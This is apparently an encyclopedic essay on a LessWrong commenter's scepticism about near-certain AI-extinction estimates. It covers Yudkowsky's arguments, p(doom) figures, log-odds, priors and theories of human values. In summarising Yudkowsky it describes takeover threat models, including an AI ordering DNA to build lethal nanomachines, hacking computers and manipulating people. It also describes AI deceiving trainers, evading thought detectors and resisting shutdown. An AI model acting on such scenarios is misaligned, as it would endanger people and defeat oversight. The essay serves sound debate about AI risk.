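# shminux's doubts about AI doom arguments and near-certain estimates of catastrophe

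## Who shminux is and what the dispute over AI doom is about

shminux is the pseudonym of a long-standing commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, its more technical companion site. Some of the best-known writers on these forums hold that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. shminux doubts that anybody is in a position to be so sure, and has the same doubt about people who are sure that nothing of the kind will happen.

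The account is now called Shmi. Its record consists of a few posts, a "shortform" page (LessWrong's place for remarks too slight to make a post) and a large number of comments, rather than a book or paper. Many of the comments are only a sentence or two long, and they cover physics, decision puzzles and the future of software as well as AI risk. Even the post that states the doubt most directly, *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* (2023), is only a few paragraphs long, and shminux ends it by asking whether it misrepresents the other side. Readers have to piece these views together, sometimes from little more than a question shminux put to someone else.

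Much of shminux's doubt seems to come from a general view about knowledge. In comments signed Shmi, shminux holds that people have no direct access to underlying reality and deal only with models of it. On this view, words like "real" and "exist" mean little on their own, and a claim gets its meaning from the observations it predicts. Someone with that outlook would understandably be wary of a confident forecast about a machine that nobody has built yet.

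shminux is wary of the arguments for AI doom but does not rule out extinction. In one comment, shminux imagines that AI has already caused it and guesses at a cause that requires neither weapons nor a plan by any AI. In this scenario, everything people read, watch and hear can influence them, and the influence feels like freely changing their minds. As language models improve, they put many more new ideas into circulation, and a few of those ideas could be lethal. People might come to feel that life is not worth living and, over decades, stop having children.

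Four terms recur in the dispute. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers, or humanity, intend. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. *Foom* is forum slang for a very fast rise in an AI's capability, driven by the AI improving itself. People argue about it because a fast rise might not leave time to notice mistakes, as a slow one would. A person's *p(doom)* is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

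The remaining term, *pre-paradigmatic*, comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop. It describes a field that has no agreed theory, methods or standards of evidence yet. shminux's 2023 post starts from the observation that people who work on alignment generally accept this description of their field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer whose near-certainty shminux most often has in mind, uses the word too, but he and shminux disagree about what follows from it.

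### Yudkowsky's case for near-certain doom

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment longer than almost anyone. By April 2022 he had stopped expecting humanity to survive. He wrote that month that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, and that those who cared should help it "die with dignity" instead.

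He gave the slogan a technical meaning by measuring dignity in humanity's *log odds* of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds is a step of the same size. Doubling the odds raises an even chance of survival to two in three, but raises a chance of one in a thousand only to about one in five hundred. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance was so low that doubling it would still leave it at 0% after rounding. In his view, work on the problem still counted for something, but nobody should expect it to succeed.

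Yudkowsky gave the reasons two months later in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which makes forty-three numbered points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. shminux, apologizing for the caricature, summarizes the case as saying that there are many separate ways to die, that there is only one chance to get it right, and that nobody has step-by-step instructions. The summary is fair, though the essay supports each part with more argument than the short version suggests.

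Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one enormous and useful engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. He doesn't ask for proof of safety or a machine that shares human values exactly. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work. But he claims that nobody has this textbook and nobody will write it in time.

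The essay also assumes two ideas that the rest of its argument depends on. Orthogonality is the idea that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a machine kind. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off.

Yudkowsky's usual example of how an AI could kill everyone involves biology. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins, then pays or persuades an unwitting person to mix the results. The mixture assembles into a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound, a plan that a human can already think of, and expects something smarter than a human to find a better one. Many readers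 have found the example far-fetched, but refuting it would leave his conclusion largely unaffected. He also describes an AI that breaks into enough computers to build a successor smarter than itself, and one that understands people well enough to control them.

The number of routes to catastrophe grows with the number of developers. Yudkowsky guessed that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too, so one careful laboratory would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. He argues that somebody has to use an early AGI for a *pivotal act*, a single intervention large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His placeholder for such an act, which he says he does not actually recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. But any AI able to do something on that scale could also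 kill everyone, so an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop other laboratories.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one chance. Scientists and engineers ordinarily learn from failure, and he grants that people can learn a good deal from weaker AI systems. But he argues that someone will eventually run a system capable of killing everybody, and if that system fails, nobody will be left to learn from it. He also expects lessons from weaker systems to carry over badly. Developers can't practice catching deception on an AI that cannot yet deceive them, and if capability jumps, many safeguards may break at about the same time.

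His evidence for that last step is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people only to pass on their genes, and for most of prehistory their behaviour served that end fairly well. Then culture and technology developed very quickly by evolutionary standards, and people invented contraception. Yudkowsky gives this case great weight because, he stresses, it is the only known one in which an optimizing process has produced a general intelligence. That is also a reason for caution, because we cannot tell from one case which of its features would recur when engineers choose the training and can inspect the result along the way.

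He also thinks no one has a working method for aligning an AI. Training rewards behavior, and an AI that is biding its time can behave exactly like one that has the intended goal. Human raters make predictable errors, so a system that learns to maximize their approval also learns to exploit those errors. Looking inside the AI is of limited help, in his view, because researchers cannot yet read its plans, and training it against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. He sees two broad strategies and expects both to fail. The first, building an AI that wants what humanity would want on reflection, is too complicated for a first attempt. The second, building one that accepts correction, runs into instrumental convergence, since an AI that has been shut down cannot finish its task. MIRI had looked for a mathematical description of an agent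 that would let itself be shut down, and had not found one.

Together, these points make a strong argument that the danger is serious, but near-certainty requires a further claim. Yudkowsky made it in April 2022, when he wrote that in a complicated and untested domain, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has a 0% chance. He compared alignment to building rocket prototypes and to computer security, where things go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. He admitted that he was bound to be mistaken about many things, but he did not expect his mistakes to help, just as an engineer who has misunderstood rocketry does not usually find that the rocket flies better than planned. He therefore treats ignorance as evidence for disaster. Most of the move from "probably" to "almost certainly" depends on that judgement, which rests on his sense of what kind of problem alignment is, and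 nobody has been able to test that.

The claim that there is only one chance also depends heavily on foom. One commenter under *AGI Ruin* pointed out that many alignment researchers instead work from the assumption that no project will pull far ahead of the rest and that smaller disasters will come first, early enough for developers to learn from them. In that case there would be no single critical moment and no need for a single pivotal act. Another commenter thought that people who agreed on the speed of AI progress would have little left to argue about. That probably goes too far, since much of the essay is about the lack of any method for aligning AI.

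Yudkowsky's position has hardly softened since, but he and his colleagues have changed how they act on it. MIRI (2024) reported in its April newsletter that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development. It said that public communication and policy were now its top priority. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the argument for a general audience. They hold that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own that conflict with human ones, and that the ensuing contest "wouldn't even be close".

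To show how an AI's goals go astray, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one trained to paint a barn red. It may end up caring about smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks, since any of these would have produced a red barn during training. Nobody can say which of them it would pursue once it became much smarter. In AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the central claim is that if humans build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, which is a little more guarded than the book's title. Yudkowsky and Soares want work on superintelligence to stop immediately.

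### How far informed estimates differ

Few people who take the danger seriously are this sure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, collected some of the best-known values of p(doom). Yudkowsky's is above 95%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, is above 80%, while Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said only that his is above zero. In the same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, this shocked many people who had never heard AI researchers give such numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

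Hubinger's estimate is for extinction within a set period, whereas Amodei's has no stated deadline and could include outcomes much less severe than extinction. Secondhand reports can also change the details, as when Shendruk at one point turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030". These differences in definition can explain some of the spread, but hardly a gap between 10% and 95%.

A more careful survey found much the same disagreement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity, using a common question and deadline. Shendruk reports that answers on the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% within nearly every group. The highest group median was 4.75%, among general experts on existential risk. The participants had not seen what AI systems did in the four years after the survey,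 but their answers show that informed people can disagree widely even when asked the same question.

Shendruk concludes that the numbers are worthless hunches, because AI has never caused an extinction and there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom). He has complained that the chance of doom depends on what people decide to do, that two people can state the same number for very different reasons, and that people now use the figure like an astrological sign. He objects to quoting a single number, but he is no less confident of the outcome.

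Others decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe. In 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he was not an expert and did not share the founder's level of alarm, because he did not really know how worried he ought to be. He still thought the question was worth the effort, since he estimated that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives.

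## The argument against very high and very low probabilities of extinction

shminux published *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* on LessWrong on 30 April 2023. The argument is short. Because alignment is pre-paradigmatic, nobody has a tested theory of how a superintelligence would behave, and nobody has observed one. Yet some people are almost sure that AI will kill everyone. Others are almost sure that it will turn out like earlier disruptive inventions, which on their account have all done more good than harm. shminux can see the logic in both positions, but not how either side gets from there to near-certainty.

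shminux's own default is more cautious and comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In an essay on what he called "epistemic learned helplessness", Alexander described reading cranks on ancient history and finding each of them convincing, although they contradicted one another. He concluded that someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a subject is right not to change their mind whenever they lose an argument about it. shminux applies this to AI: without hard data to check their reasoning against, people should allow for mistakes that they cannot find. Yudkowsky once compared the human mind to a lens that can see its own flaws and so correct for them. shminux would settle for a lens that knows it has flaws, even if it can't say where they are.

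This advice works better for ancient history than for AI. Alexander could fall back on what professional archaeologists think, but a pre-paradigmatic field has no settled expert opinion. Someone who refuses to be moved by arguments about AI will probably go on assuming that life will continue much as before, which is itself a fairly confident forecast. shminux avoids this by doubting the optimists as well. Alexander doesn't find uncertainty reassuring either. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing, roughly, that nobody can foresee what AI will do and so we should go ahead with it. Alexander put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%. One LessWrong commenter drew a more natural conclusion than Cowen's, and one very close to shminux's view, that radical uncertainty ought to make optimists more worried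 and extreme pessimists like Yudkowsky less so.

The first commenter on the post asked how well shminux's confident beliefs had held up in other subjects, and recommended making conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if there are no giant surprises soon. shminux answered that there had recently been giant surprises in both directions and more were likely, so it seemed "folly to be very confident in any specific outcome".

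In another exchange under the post, a commenter argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was poor at mathematics and strategy, that its successor would improve less, and that a model without those skills could not threaten humanity's existence. shminux thought this possible but was less pessimistic about future capabilities, and much less sure. The commenter was wrong about mathematics. AI became so good at it that, as Gowers recounts, Jacob Tsimerman announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was giving up mathematical research, partly because he saw little future for the kind he liked doing. This is only one failed forecast, and an optimistic one, but the argument behind it was confident and quite detailed, and it went wrong in only about three years.

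### Replies that draw confidence from ignorance

Several commenters replied that people can be confident of an outcome without knowing the details. One asked readers to imagine piloting an airliner that has lost every control except engine throttle. Pilots with no good theory of how to steer with the throttle can't predict how long the flight will last or where it will end, but they know that the plane will stop somehow and that only a small fraction of the possible ways of stopping are good.

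Someone asked in response how the commenter had established that humanity was on such an airliner, and pointed out that a ship nobody can steer just bobs about harmlessly. This seems to me the right question to press, because

 the pessimistic answer about the airliner rests on mature physics and a long record of crashes. Pilots know about gravity and about what happens when a plane hits the ground at speed. Nobody has comparable knowledge about where AI development will come to rest. The analogy does show that ignorance about steering is compatible with confidence about the outcome, but only for someone who already knows that most outcomes are bad.

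The commenter who recommended conditional forecasts suggested a different way to become confident, starting at 50% and then looking at the structure of the arguments. If the arguments for doom are disjunctive (any one of several paths would be enough) while the arguments for safety are conjunctive (many things must all go right), the probability of doom should rise quickly. It can rise even for someone who can't judge each argument in detail, as long as the process producing the arguments is only somewhat biased.

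The arithmetic is correct if the paths are independent. Ten independent paths to catastrophe, each with a 20% chance, give a total chance of about 89%. But the paths in Yudkowsky's case are not independent, since engineered microbes, stolen computers and mass manipulation all require an AI that is far more capable than people and hostile to their interests. Suppose that the chance of such an AI is 50%, and that each path would then have a 40% chance of working. Each path still has a 20% chance overall, but the total is now just under 50%, and extra paths cannot raise it above 50%. The proviso about bias is also hard to meet on a forum where many people have spent years looking for ways that AI could go wrong.

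People can also make the argument in reverse. *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident*, a LessWrong post from about the same period, argues that anyone who puts doom above 50% is overconfident, though the mathematics teacher who wrote it calls misaligned AI the largest existential threat. The teacher writes that the case for doom has many links, each with at least a small chance of failing, which amounts to a "swiss-cheese defense against doom". One commenter answered that somebody could write the mirror image of this post, because every plan for survival also has many parts that might fail. Another joked that whoever gets to choose the baseline "is the sovereign". If doom requires ten independent steps with a 90% chance each, its probability is about 35%. If survival requires ten such steps, the probability of doom is about 65%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome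 is assumed to need every step to succeed.

A commenter under shminux's post, whose own p(doom) was a "fuzzy" 90% or more, replied that if most futures really do end in extinction, a high estimate is correct whatever state the science is in. The commenter reasoned that someone who is maximally uncertain about the future should expect the atoms of the solar system to end up in a random arrangement. Almost no arrangement contains anything people value, so maximal uncertainty leads to near-certain doom. The commenter admitted that this was an oversimplification and that the assumption of maximal uncertainty might be unjustified.

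Another commenter objected that the number of ways something can happen does not determine how probable it is. There could be an enormous number of bad outcomes, each so improbable that together they hardly matter, and one good outcome with nearly all the probability. The atoms argument would also lead to false conclusions in ordinary cases. Someone maximally uncertain about how the atoms in a room will be arranged tomorrow would expect everybody in it to be dead by then, but we know enough about rooms not to be that uncertain. The argument supports doom only if a superintelligence will rearrange matter on a huge scale and its goals will be close to random from a human point of view. Yudkowsky argues for both, but they are substantive claims about AI, and shminux asks how anyone can be nearly certain of them.

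The first point shminux makes is about what people have good enough reason to believe now. It still holds if a forecast of 99% turns out to be right, because a forecaster in a field with no sound theory can be right without having had good reason.

### Log odds and the range from 10% to 90%

Shminux made the clearest concession in response to a reply about the amount of evidence behind a probability estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a fixed factor. That factor is how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. As a result, some changes in probability that look large require less evidence than others that look tiny.

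| Change in p(doom) | Odds of doom before | Odds of doom after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 99 | 101 |
| 10% to 90% | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 | 81 |
| 90% to 95% | 9 to 1 | 19 to 1 | about 2.1 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 11 |
| 99% to 99.99% | 99 to 1 | 9,999 to 1 | 101 |

The commenter concluded that 10% and 90% are not very far apart. Moving a strange idea from negligible to possible takes slightly more evidence than moving it from possible to very likely. Because people also start from different assumptions and count possible outcomes differently, the commenter thought exact percentages meant little and suggested five grades instead: almost impossible, very unlikely, maybe, very likely and almost certain.

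shminux agreed that 10%, 50% and 90% were all "not unreasonable" in a pre-paradigmatic field, and said that anything more confident seemed to hit the limits of what people understand. The commenter was surprised, having taken the post to mean that 90% was too high.

A factor of 81 is still a good deal of evidence, equivalent to between six and seven independent observations that are each twice as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. In a field without agreed methods, people disagree about how much a given observation counts. Many would take an AI's good behavior in tests as evidence of safety, but Yudkowsky gives it very little weight. Small disagreements like this, repeated over several observations, are enough to lead one person to estimate 10% and another 90%. The log-odds argument therefore helps explain why informed estimates differ so much, and it gives some support to shminux's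 view that none of them is secure.

This objection gives less support to shminux's upper limit. Going from 90% to 95% takes evidence only about twice as likely under doom as under survival, so it is hard to see why 90% would be reasonable and 95% would not. The objection has more force against Yudkowsky's April 2022 estimate that humanity's chance of survival rounds to 0%. A survival chance below half a percent means odds of at least 199 to 1 in favor of doom, about 22 times the odds at 90%.

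Few people are that confident. In early 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed some estimates: about 30% for people working in alignment, 35% for the forecaster Eli Lifland, 50% for Holden Karnofsky on a somewhat different question, and above 90% for Yudkowsky. Alexander warned that the list made Yudkowsky look more isolated than he was, because other pessimists had not given public numbers or were less well known. A commenter under shminux's post guessed that only a minority of LessWrong users would put doom above 99%, and that uncertain people were less likely to speak up. After the concession, shminux's criticism therefore applies to a fairly small group of pessimists.

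The argument applies to many more optimists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the highest median of any group for extinction by 2100 was 4.75%, well below 10%. shminux set no deadline, so the comparison is not exact, but a lower limit of 10% would make the typical expert on existential risk too confident of safety. Participants in the thread hardly discussed this side of the argument. shminux admitted having little confidence in the post's description of the optimists' case, and one commenter thought AI so obviously different from other technologies that the counterargument was hard to imagine.

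The log-odds commenter also thought that five grades were enough for deciding what to do, since the stakes are so high. That is true of precautions that require little sacrifice, which are worth taking at 10% or at 90%, but less clearly true of a worldwide halt to advanced AI, which would mean giving up large benefits. Expected losses depend on the probability itself, not its logarithm, so the expected number of deaths is nine times higher at 90% than at 10%.

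### Fifty-fifty and the choice of prior

A commenter under *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* argued for a probability of 50%, which may seem natural if very high and very low estimates are both unjustified. The commenter appears to be shminux, judging by the argument and the description of the field as "pre-paradigmatic". The commenter argued that the outcome is unpredictable once AI transforms the world, and that nobody should treat human survival as the privileged hypothesis. Anyone who doesn't claim to know something about superintelligence should therefore give survival a 50/50 chance, according to the comment.

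Another commenter objected that this would make alignment research pointless. If the chance is 50% whatever anyone does, people can't make AI safer or more dangerous, even if they try. The commenter also objected to how the *prior*, the probability a person assigns before looking at the evidence, was chosen. When a person spreads a prior evenly over the possibilities, the result depends on how they list them, even though the method sounds neutral.

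Suppose that every number of survivors, from zero up to some maximum, is equally likely. With a maximum of eight billion, roughly the present population, the chance that nobody survives is about one in eight billion. The commenter used the population of an intergalactic civilization as the maximum, which makes extinction even less likely. Or suppose that each person independently has a 50/50 chance of survival. Then the number of survivors is almost certainly within a few hundred thousand of four billion, and the chance that everyone dies is one half to the power of eight billion. The commenter did not think these were good arguments, but could not see how they differed in structure from the argument for 50/50.

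The deaths of different people in an AI catastrophe would have common causes, so treating them as separate coin tosses is plainly wrong. Survival and extinction are at least the two outcomes that people are arguing about. This difference doesn't rescue the original proposal, because choosing a sensible way to divide up the future requires some knowledge of how AI might affect people, and the proposal was meant for those who claim no such knowledge. The atoms argument has the same weakness. It makes doom nearly certain by spreading probability evenly over arrangements of matter, but spreading it evenly over numbers of survivors would make doom nearly impossible.

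The commenter, who appears to be shminux, accepted that the choice of prior matters but said the original point was only that long-term prediction in such a field is "a fool's errand". The reply then considered both sides. An AI that killed half of humanity, as Thanos does in the Marvel films, would make little sense, and major forces have wiped out whole species before, but a calamity with varied effects might leave pockets of survivors. Since nobody can tell in advance which past events AI will resemble, the commenter suggested calling this Knightian uncertainty.

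The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities, such as those of a roulette wheel, from situations in which nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities. It describes shminux's position better than 50/50 does. It also fits the earlier concession, if we read "10%, 50% or 90%" as a range that we cannot narrow with what we now know. The other commenter preferred to reason in the normal way with very wide margins of error, which is much the same in practice.

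A Bayesian can object that people still have to act, and that their choices imply some probability whether or not they state one. This objection is serious, but it doesn't require anyone to pretend the number is precise. Someone who accepts the whole range can still ask which policies look acceptable at both ends. Doing nothing looks very bad at a 90% chance of extinction and is hard to defend even at 10%, so Knightian uncertainty is a weak reason to ignore the problem.

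### Whether to state p(doom) as a number

Despite these doubts, shminux was puzzled by Yudkowsky's complaints about p(doom). Shminux disliked the number too, but had thought the whole point of Yudkowsky's Bayesian approach was to express odds and calculate expected values.

Another commenter answered by quoting Yudkowsky's reasons. Yudkowsky compared the figure to an astrological sign, and said that his own estimates were rough log odds and that forcing intuitions into that form might distort one's thinking. He added that most people have never had the basic training in calibration (giving 70% to things that happen about 70% of the time) that they would need to state such a number meaningfully. The commenter thought this was consistent with Yudkowsky's other writing, reading him as holding that the laws of probability govern sound reasoning and are useful for checking it, without expecting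 people to calculate a probability for everything.

His strongest reason is probably that the chance of doom depends on what people do. Suppose someone thinks doom is 95% likely if AI companies carry on and 5% likely if governments stop them, and considers the two equally likely. That person's p(doom) is 50%. Someone else may put doom at 50% whatever governments do. They report the same number, but only the first has reason to campaign for a halt.

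So shminux's puzzle has a reasonable answer, but it doesn't resolve the main disagreement. Yudkowsky is still almost certain of what will happen if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and shminux doubts that conditional forecast too.

The dispute reached a much wider public in September 2026, after Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported a rise in questions about p(doom), and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the habit of making up a number because there are too many considerations to keep in one's head. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, came closest to shminux's argument. Gold pointed out that such an extinction has no precedent, as Shendruk also stressed, and that no established field has a track record of predicting one.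 Yet most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, Gold argued, will take it for an expert estimate.

Gold has a good point about how the public hears such numbers, but goes further than shminux, who accepts 10% as a reasonable belief. Gowers responded differently to the same ignorance. Until recently he had worried more about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. He took this as a reason to start thinking about it seriously, which is perhaps more useful than choosing a number or refusing to choose one.

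On the shortform page, shminux was still trying to reconcile two beliefs that many people on LessWrong hold. One is that a singularity has begun or soon will, so the period over which anyone can predict events is shrinking fast. The other is that a superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone. The best analogy shminux had found so far was a rising river, which people know will overflow its banks, but not where the water will break through first.

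The analogy shows that the two beliefs are consistent. A chess beginner can likewise be sure of losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing any of the moves. But people who live beside a river can measure the water level and the height of the banks, and the beginner knows how such games usually end. Nobody has comparable measurements or a record of earlier cases for AI.

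## Doubts about human values, alignment and idealized optimizers

shminux also doubts an assumption that optimists and pessimists about alignment often share, which is that human values give an AI's designers a definite target. If a person's values contradict one another, an instruction to follow them may not mean anything in particular.

### Whether brains are aligned with their own values

shminux argued this most fully in late 2022, in a discussion of *shard theory*. Two alignment researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, had proposed that human values are influences on decisions, or "shards", which rewarding experiences build up and particular situations activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, uses the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts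 that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. In time the person has something we would call valuing friendship.

In *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, the social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis (2022) took the central question to be how the brain ensures alignment with its values, and how designers could use the answer to align an AI. shminux objected that this assumes the brain has values, when it may only be producing an illusion of them out of many separate shards. A person's values are "independent at best and contradictory in many cases", shminux wrote, and they look coherent because people rationalize afterwards. The results are usually mild, such as shminux writing the comment instead of doing something that earned money, but some people take drugs they don't want to take. shminux also linked to Ivan Krylov's fable in which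 a swan, a pike and a crayfish try to pull a cart together, but each pulls in a different direction and the cart doesn't move.

Anthis thought the answer depended on what counts as a value. If our value is reproduction, which evolution selected for, then a craving for sugar is a failure of alignment, but if the craving is itself the value, the brain is doing well. Anthis also asked what makes the synthesis an illusion if the person goes about life without being constantly insane or paralyzed. Anthis said that people can fill a container with water and stop, whereas Mickey Mouse, the sorcerer's apprentice in *Fantasia*, enchants a broom to do it and floods the place. Anthis also said that values are often closely correlated, as when the wish for enjoyable experiences and the wish to satisfy hunger both lead to a good meal. Anthis added that alignment cannot require satisfying every value completely,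 because that is almost always impossible.

Turner suggested dropping the word "values" and asking instead how the genome, in a given culture, reliably produces influences that lead people to help their family and friends. That question must have an answer, because people do help them.

Anthis was right that "independent at best" is too strong, and Turner's question about where values come from avoids the dispute over whether the brain's values are illusory. But someone could know exactly how an addict came to want both the drug and a life without it, and still not know which desire an AI should serve.

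### Extrapolated values and definable preferences

Yudkowsky had proposed an answer to this in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). Roughly, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wished to be. For example, an addict who knew more would presumably want to quit. But the word "coherent" reflects a large assumption that people's idealized wishes would agree well enough for an AI to act on them.

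Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on this problem longer than most researchers, later argued that "value extrapolation" was necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. shminux asked how this differed from CEV and what progress the field had made in ten years. Armstrong answered that CEV extrapolates the person, by defining an idealized version of them and deriving the values from it. He distrusted that approach because the idealization could drift toward a bad endpoint. His own method extrapolates concepts from one model of the world to another, and its early steps don't require knowing anything about human psychology, or even that humans exist.

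In the interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), Armstrong described the underlying problem as *model splintering*, in which the concepts a system was built on stop fitting the world. For example, an AI that has learned what a person is from ordinary human beings might encounter a digital copy of one. It would have to extend the concept, but its training may not determine how. Armstrong's approach is a real alternative to CEV, although another commenter in the thread still thought the two were basically the same idea. But the approach doesn't remove shminux's difficulty, because if someone's preferences conflict in familiar situations, an AI that extends every concept correctly will carry the conflict into unfamiliar ones.

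In an earlier exchange in 2019, Armstrong was looking for "an actual grounded definition of human preferences". shminux agreed that the task was important and thought most other routes to alignment would be hard without progress on it. But shminux saw a real possibility that somebody would prove such a definition impossible "in a self-consistent way".

Mathematicians have results of roughly this kind. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of numbers to the three options can represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when a group ranks three or more options, no rule for combining the individual rankings into one consistent ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one voter decide everything. Neither result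 proves shminux's conjecture. A theorist can treat the cycle as a mistake to correct, or avoid Arrow's result by comparing how strongly people feel. But the original preferences don't determine which repair to use, so the theorist has to choose.

Gordon Seidoh Worley, one of the few other people working on the problem, thought it was quite likely impossible to solve. If so, he replied, safety would be "more about avoiding catastrophe" and ruling out approaches that clearly fail than about building toward one that clearly works. He hoped this was too pessimistic. Worley's later research plan, *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, suggests that preferences may be the wrong level for describing values. General preferences, such as liking cake better than cookies, can lead to irrational cycles, while a preference for cake at this moment does little to predict what someone would want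 in a new situation.

On the shortform page, shminux goes further and periodically shares a webcomic to explain why AI alignment "is not a coherent idea". One commenter there preferred to say that we descend from territorial apes who fought over status, mates and resources, and that humans need fixing first. The earlier arguments don't seem to support so strong a claim as incoherence. "Health" has no exact definition either, and people want contradictory things for their own bodies, but they can still know that arsenic is bad for them.

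### Whether an undefined target raises the risk

If the idea of alignment is confused, that is probably a reason to worry more, rather than less, about an AI that optimizes hard. Worley liked pizza best of all foods, but did not want a machine to conclude that it should serve pizza forever, even if it also altered Worley to enjoy every slice. shminux added that the true preference, pizza as part of an otherwise balanced diet, is hard to observe. A bounty on rat tails has a similar problem, because it gives people a reason to breed rats. If nobody can write down what people want, any goal that designers write down will differ from it somewhere, and a sufficiently powerful optimizer may find the difference.

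This is a reason for pessimism about building an AI that does what humanity would want on reflection. But Yudkowsky already considers that too complicated for a first attempt, and his case for doom does not depend on it. He counts alignment as solved if anyone survives, and survival serves nearly all human values, even contradictory ones. Anthis quotes Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, as describing the frontier of alignment research as "can we figure out how to point AGI at anything?" Defining human values would not solve that problem.

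shminux's view could lower the risk if it is true of machines as well as people. Perhaps an AI that learns from rewards also ends up with a loose bundle of impulses. Turner informally predicted something like this for an agent trained on mazes in which the exit is red and always somewhere in the right half. The agent would not simply acquire the goal of reaching the exit. It might learn one tendency to go right and another to approach red things, and follow whichever fits its surroundings. An agent like that has no single goal to pursue at the expense of everything else.

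But humans are the best example we have of such a bundle, and despite our contradictions, we have driven many other species extinct, mostly without intending to. An incoherent AI would be harder to predict than a single-minded one, which supports shminux's uncertainty more than it supports optimism.

### Agents with unlimited computing power

Much of the early theory of AI risk concerned idealized optimizers, agents that pursue a fixed goal with unlimited or nearly unlimited competence. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes and gives a program of length *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It discards the programs that conflict with its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. No computer could run it, since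 there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling which will finish.

AIXI also turned out to be less ideal than it looked. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that a bad choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The paper also considers a common standard of optimality, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard across all computable environments, so meeting it doesn't show that AIXI is better than any other policy.

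shminux raised a more practical objection in response to Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, was criticizing the view that a rational agent must have a computable function that assigns a value to every complete physical state of the universe. In one of his examples, an agent gets 10 points for pressing a button on any day it likes and loses 10 if it never does. A program that calculates the score by looking through the history of the universe for the day of the press will run forever if that day never comes. Demski proposed that the agent should instead keep an estimate of whether it will press the button and revise this as the days pass. It needs expectations about events it can think about, and these must hang together well enough that nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets.

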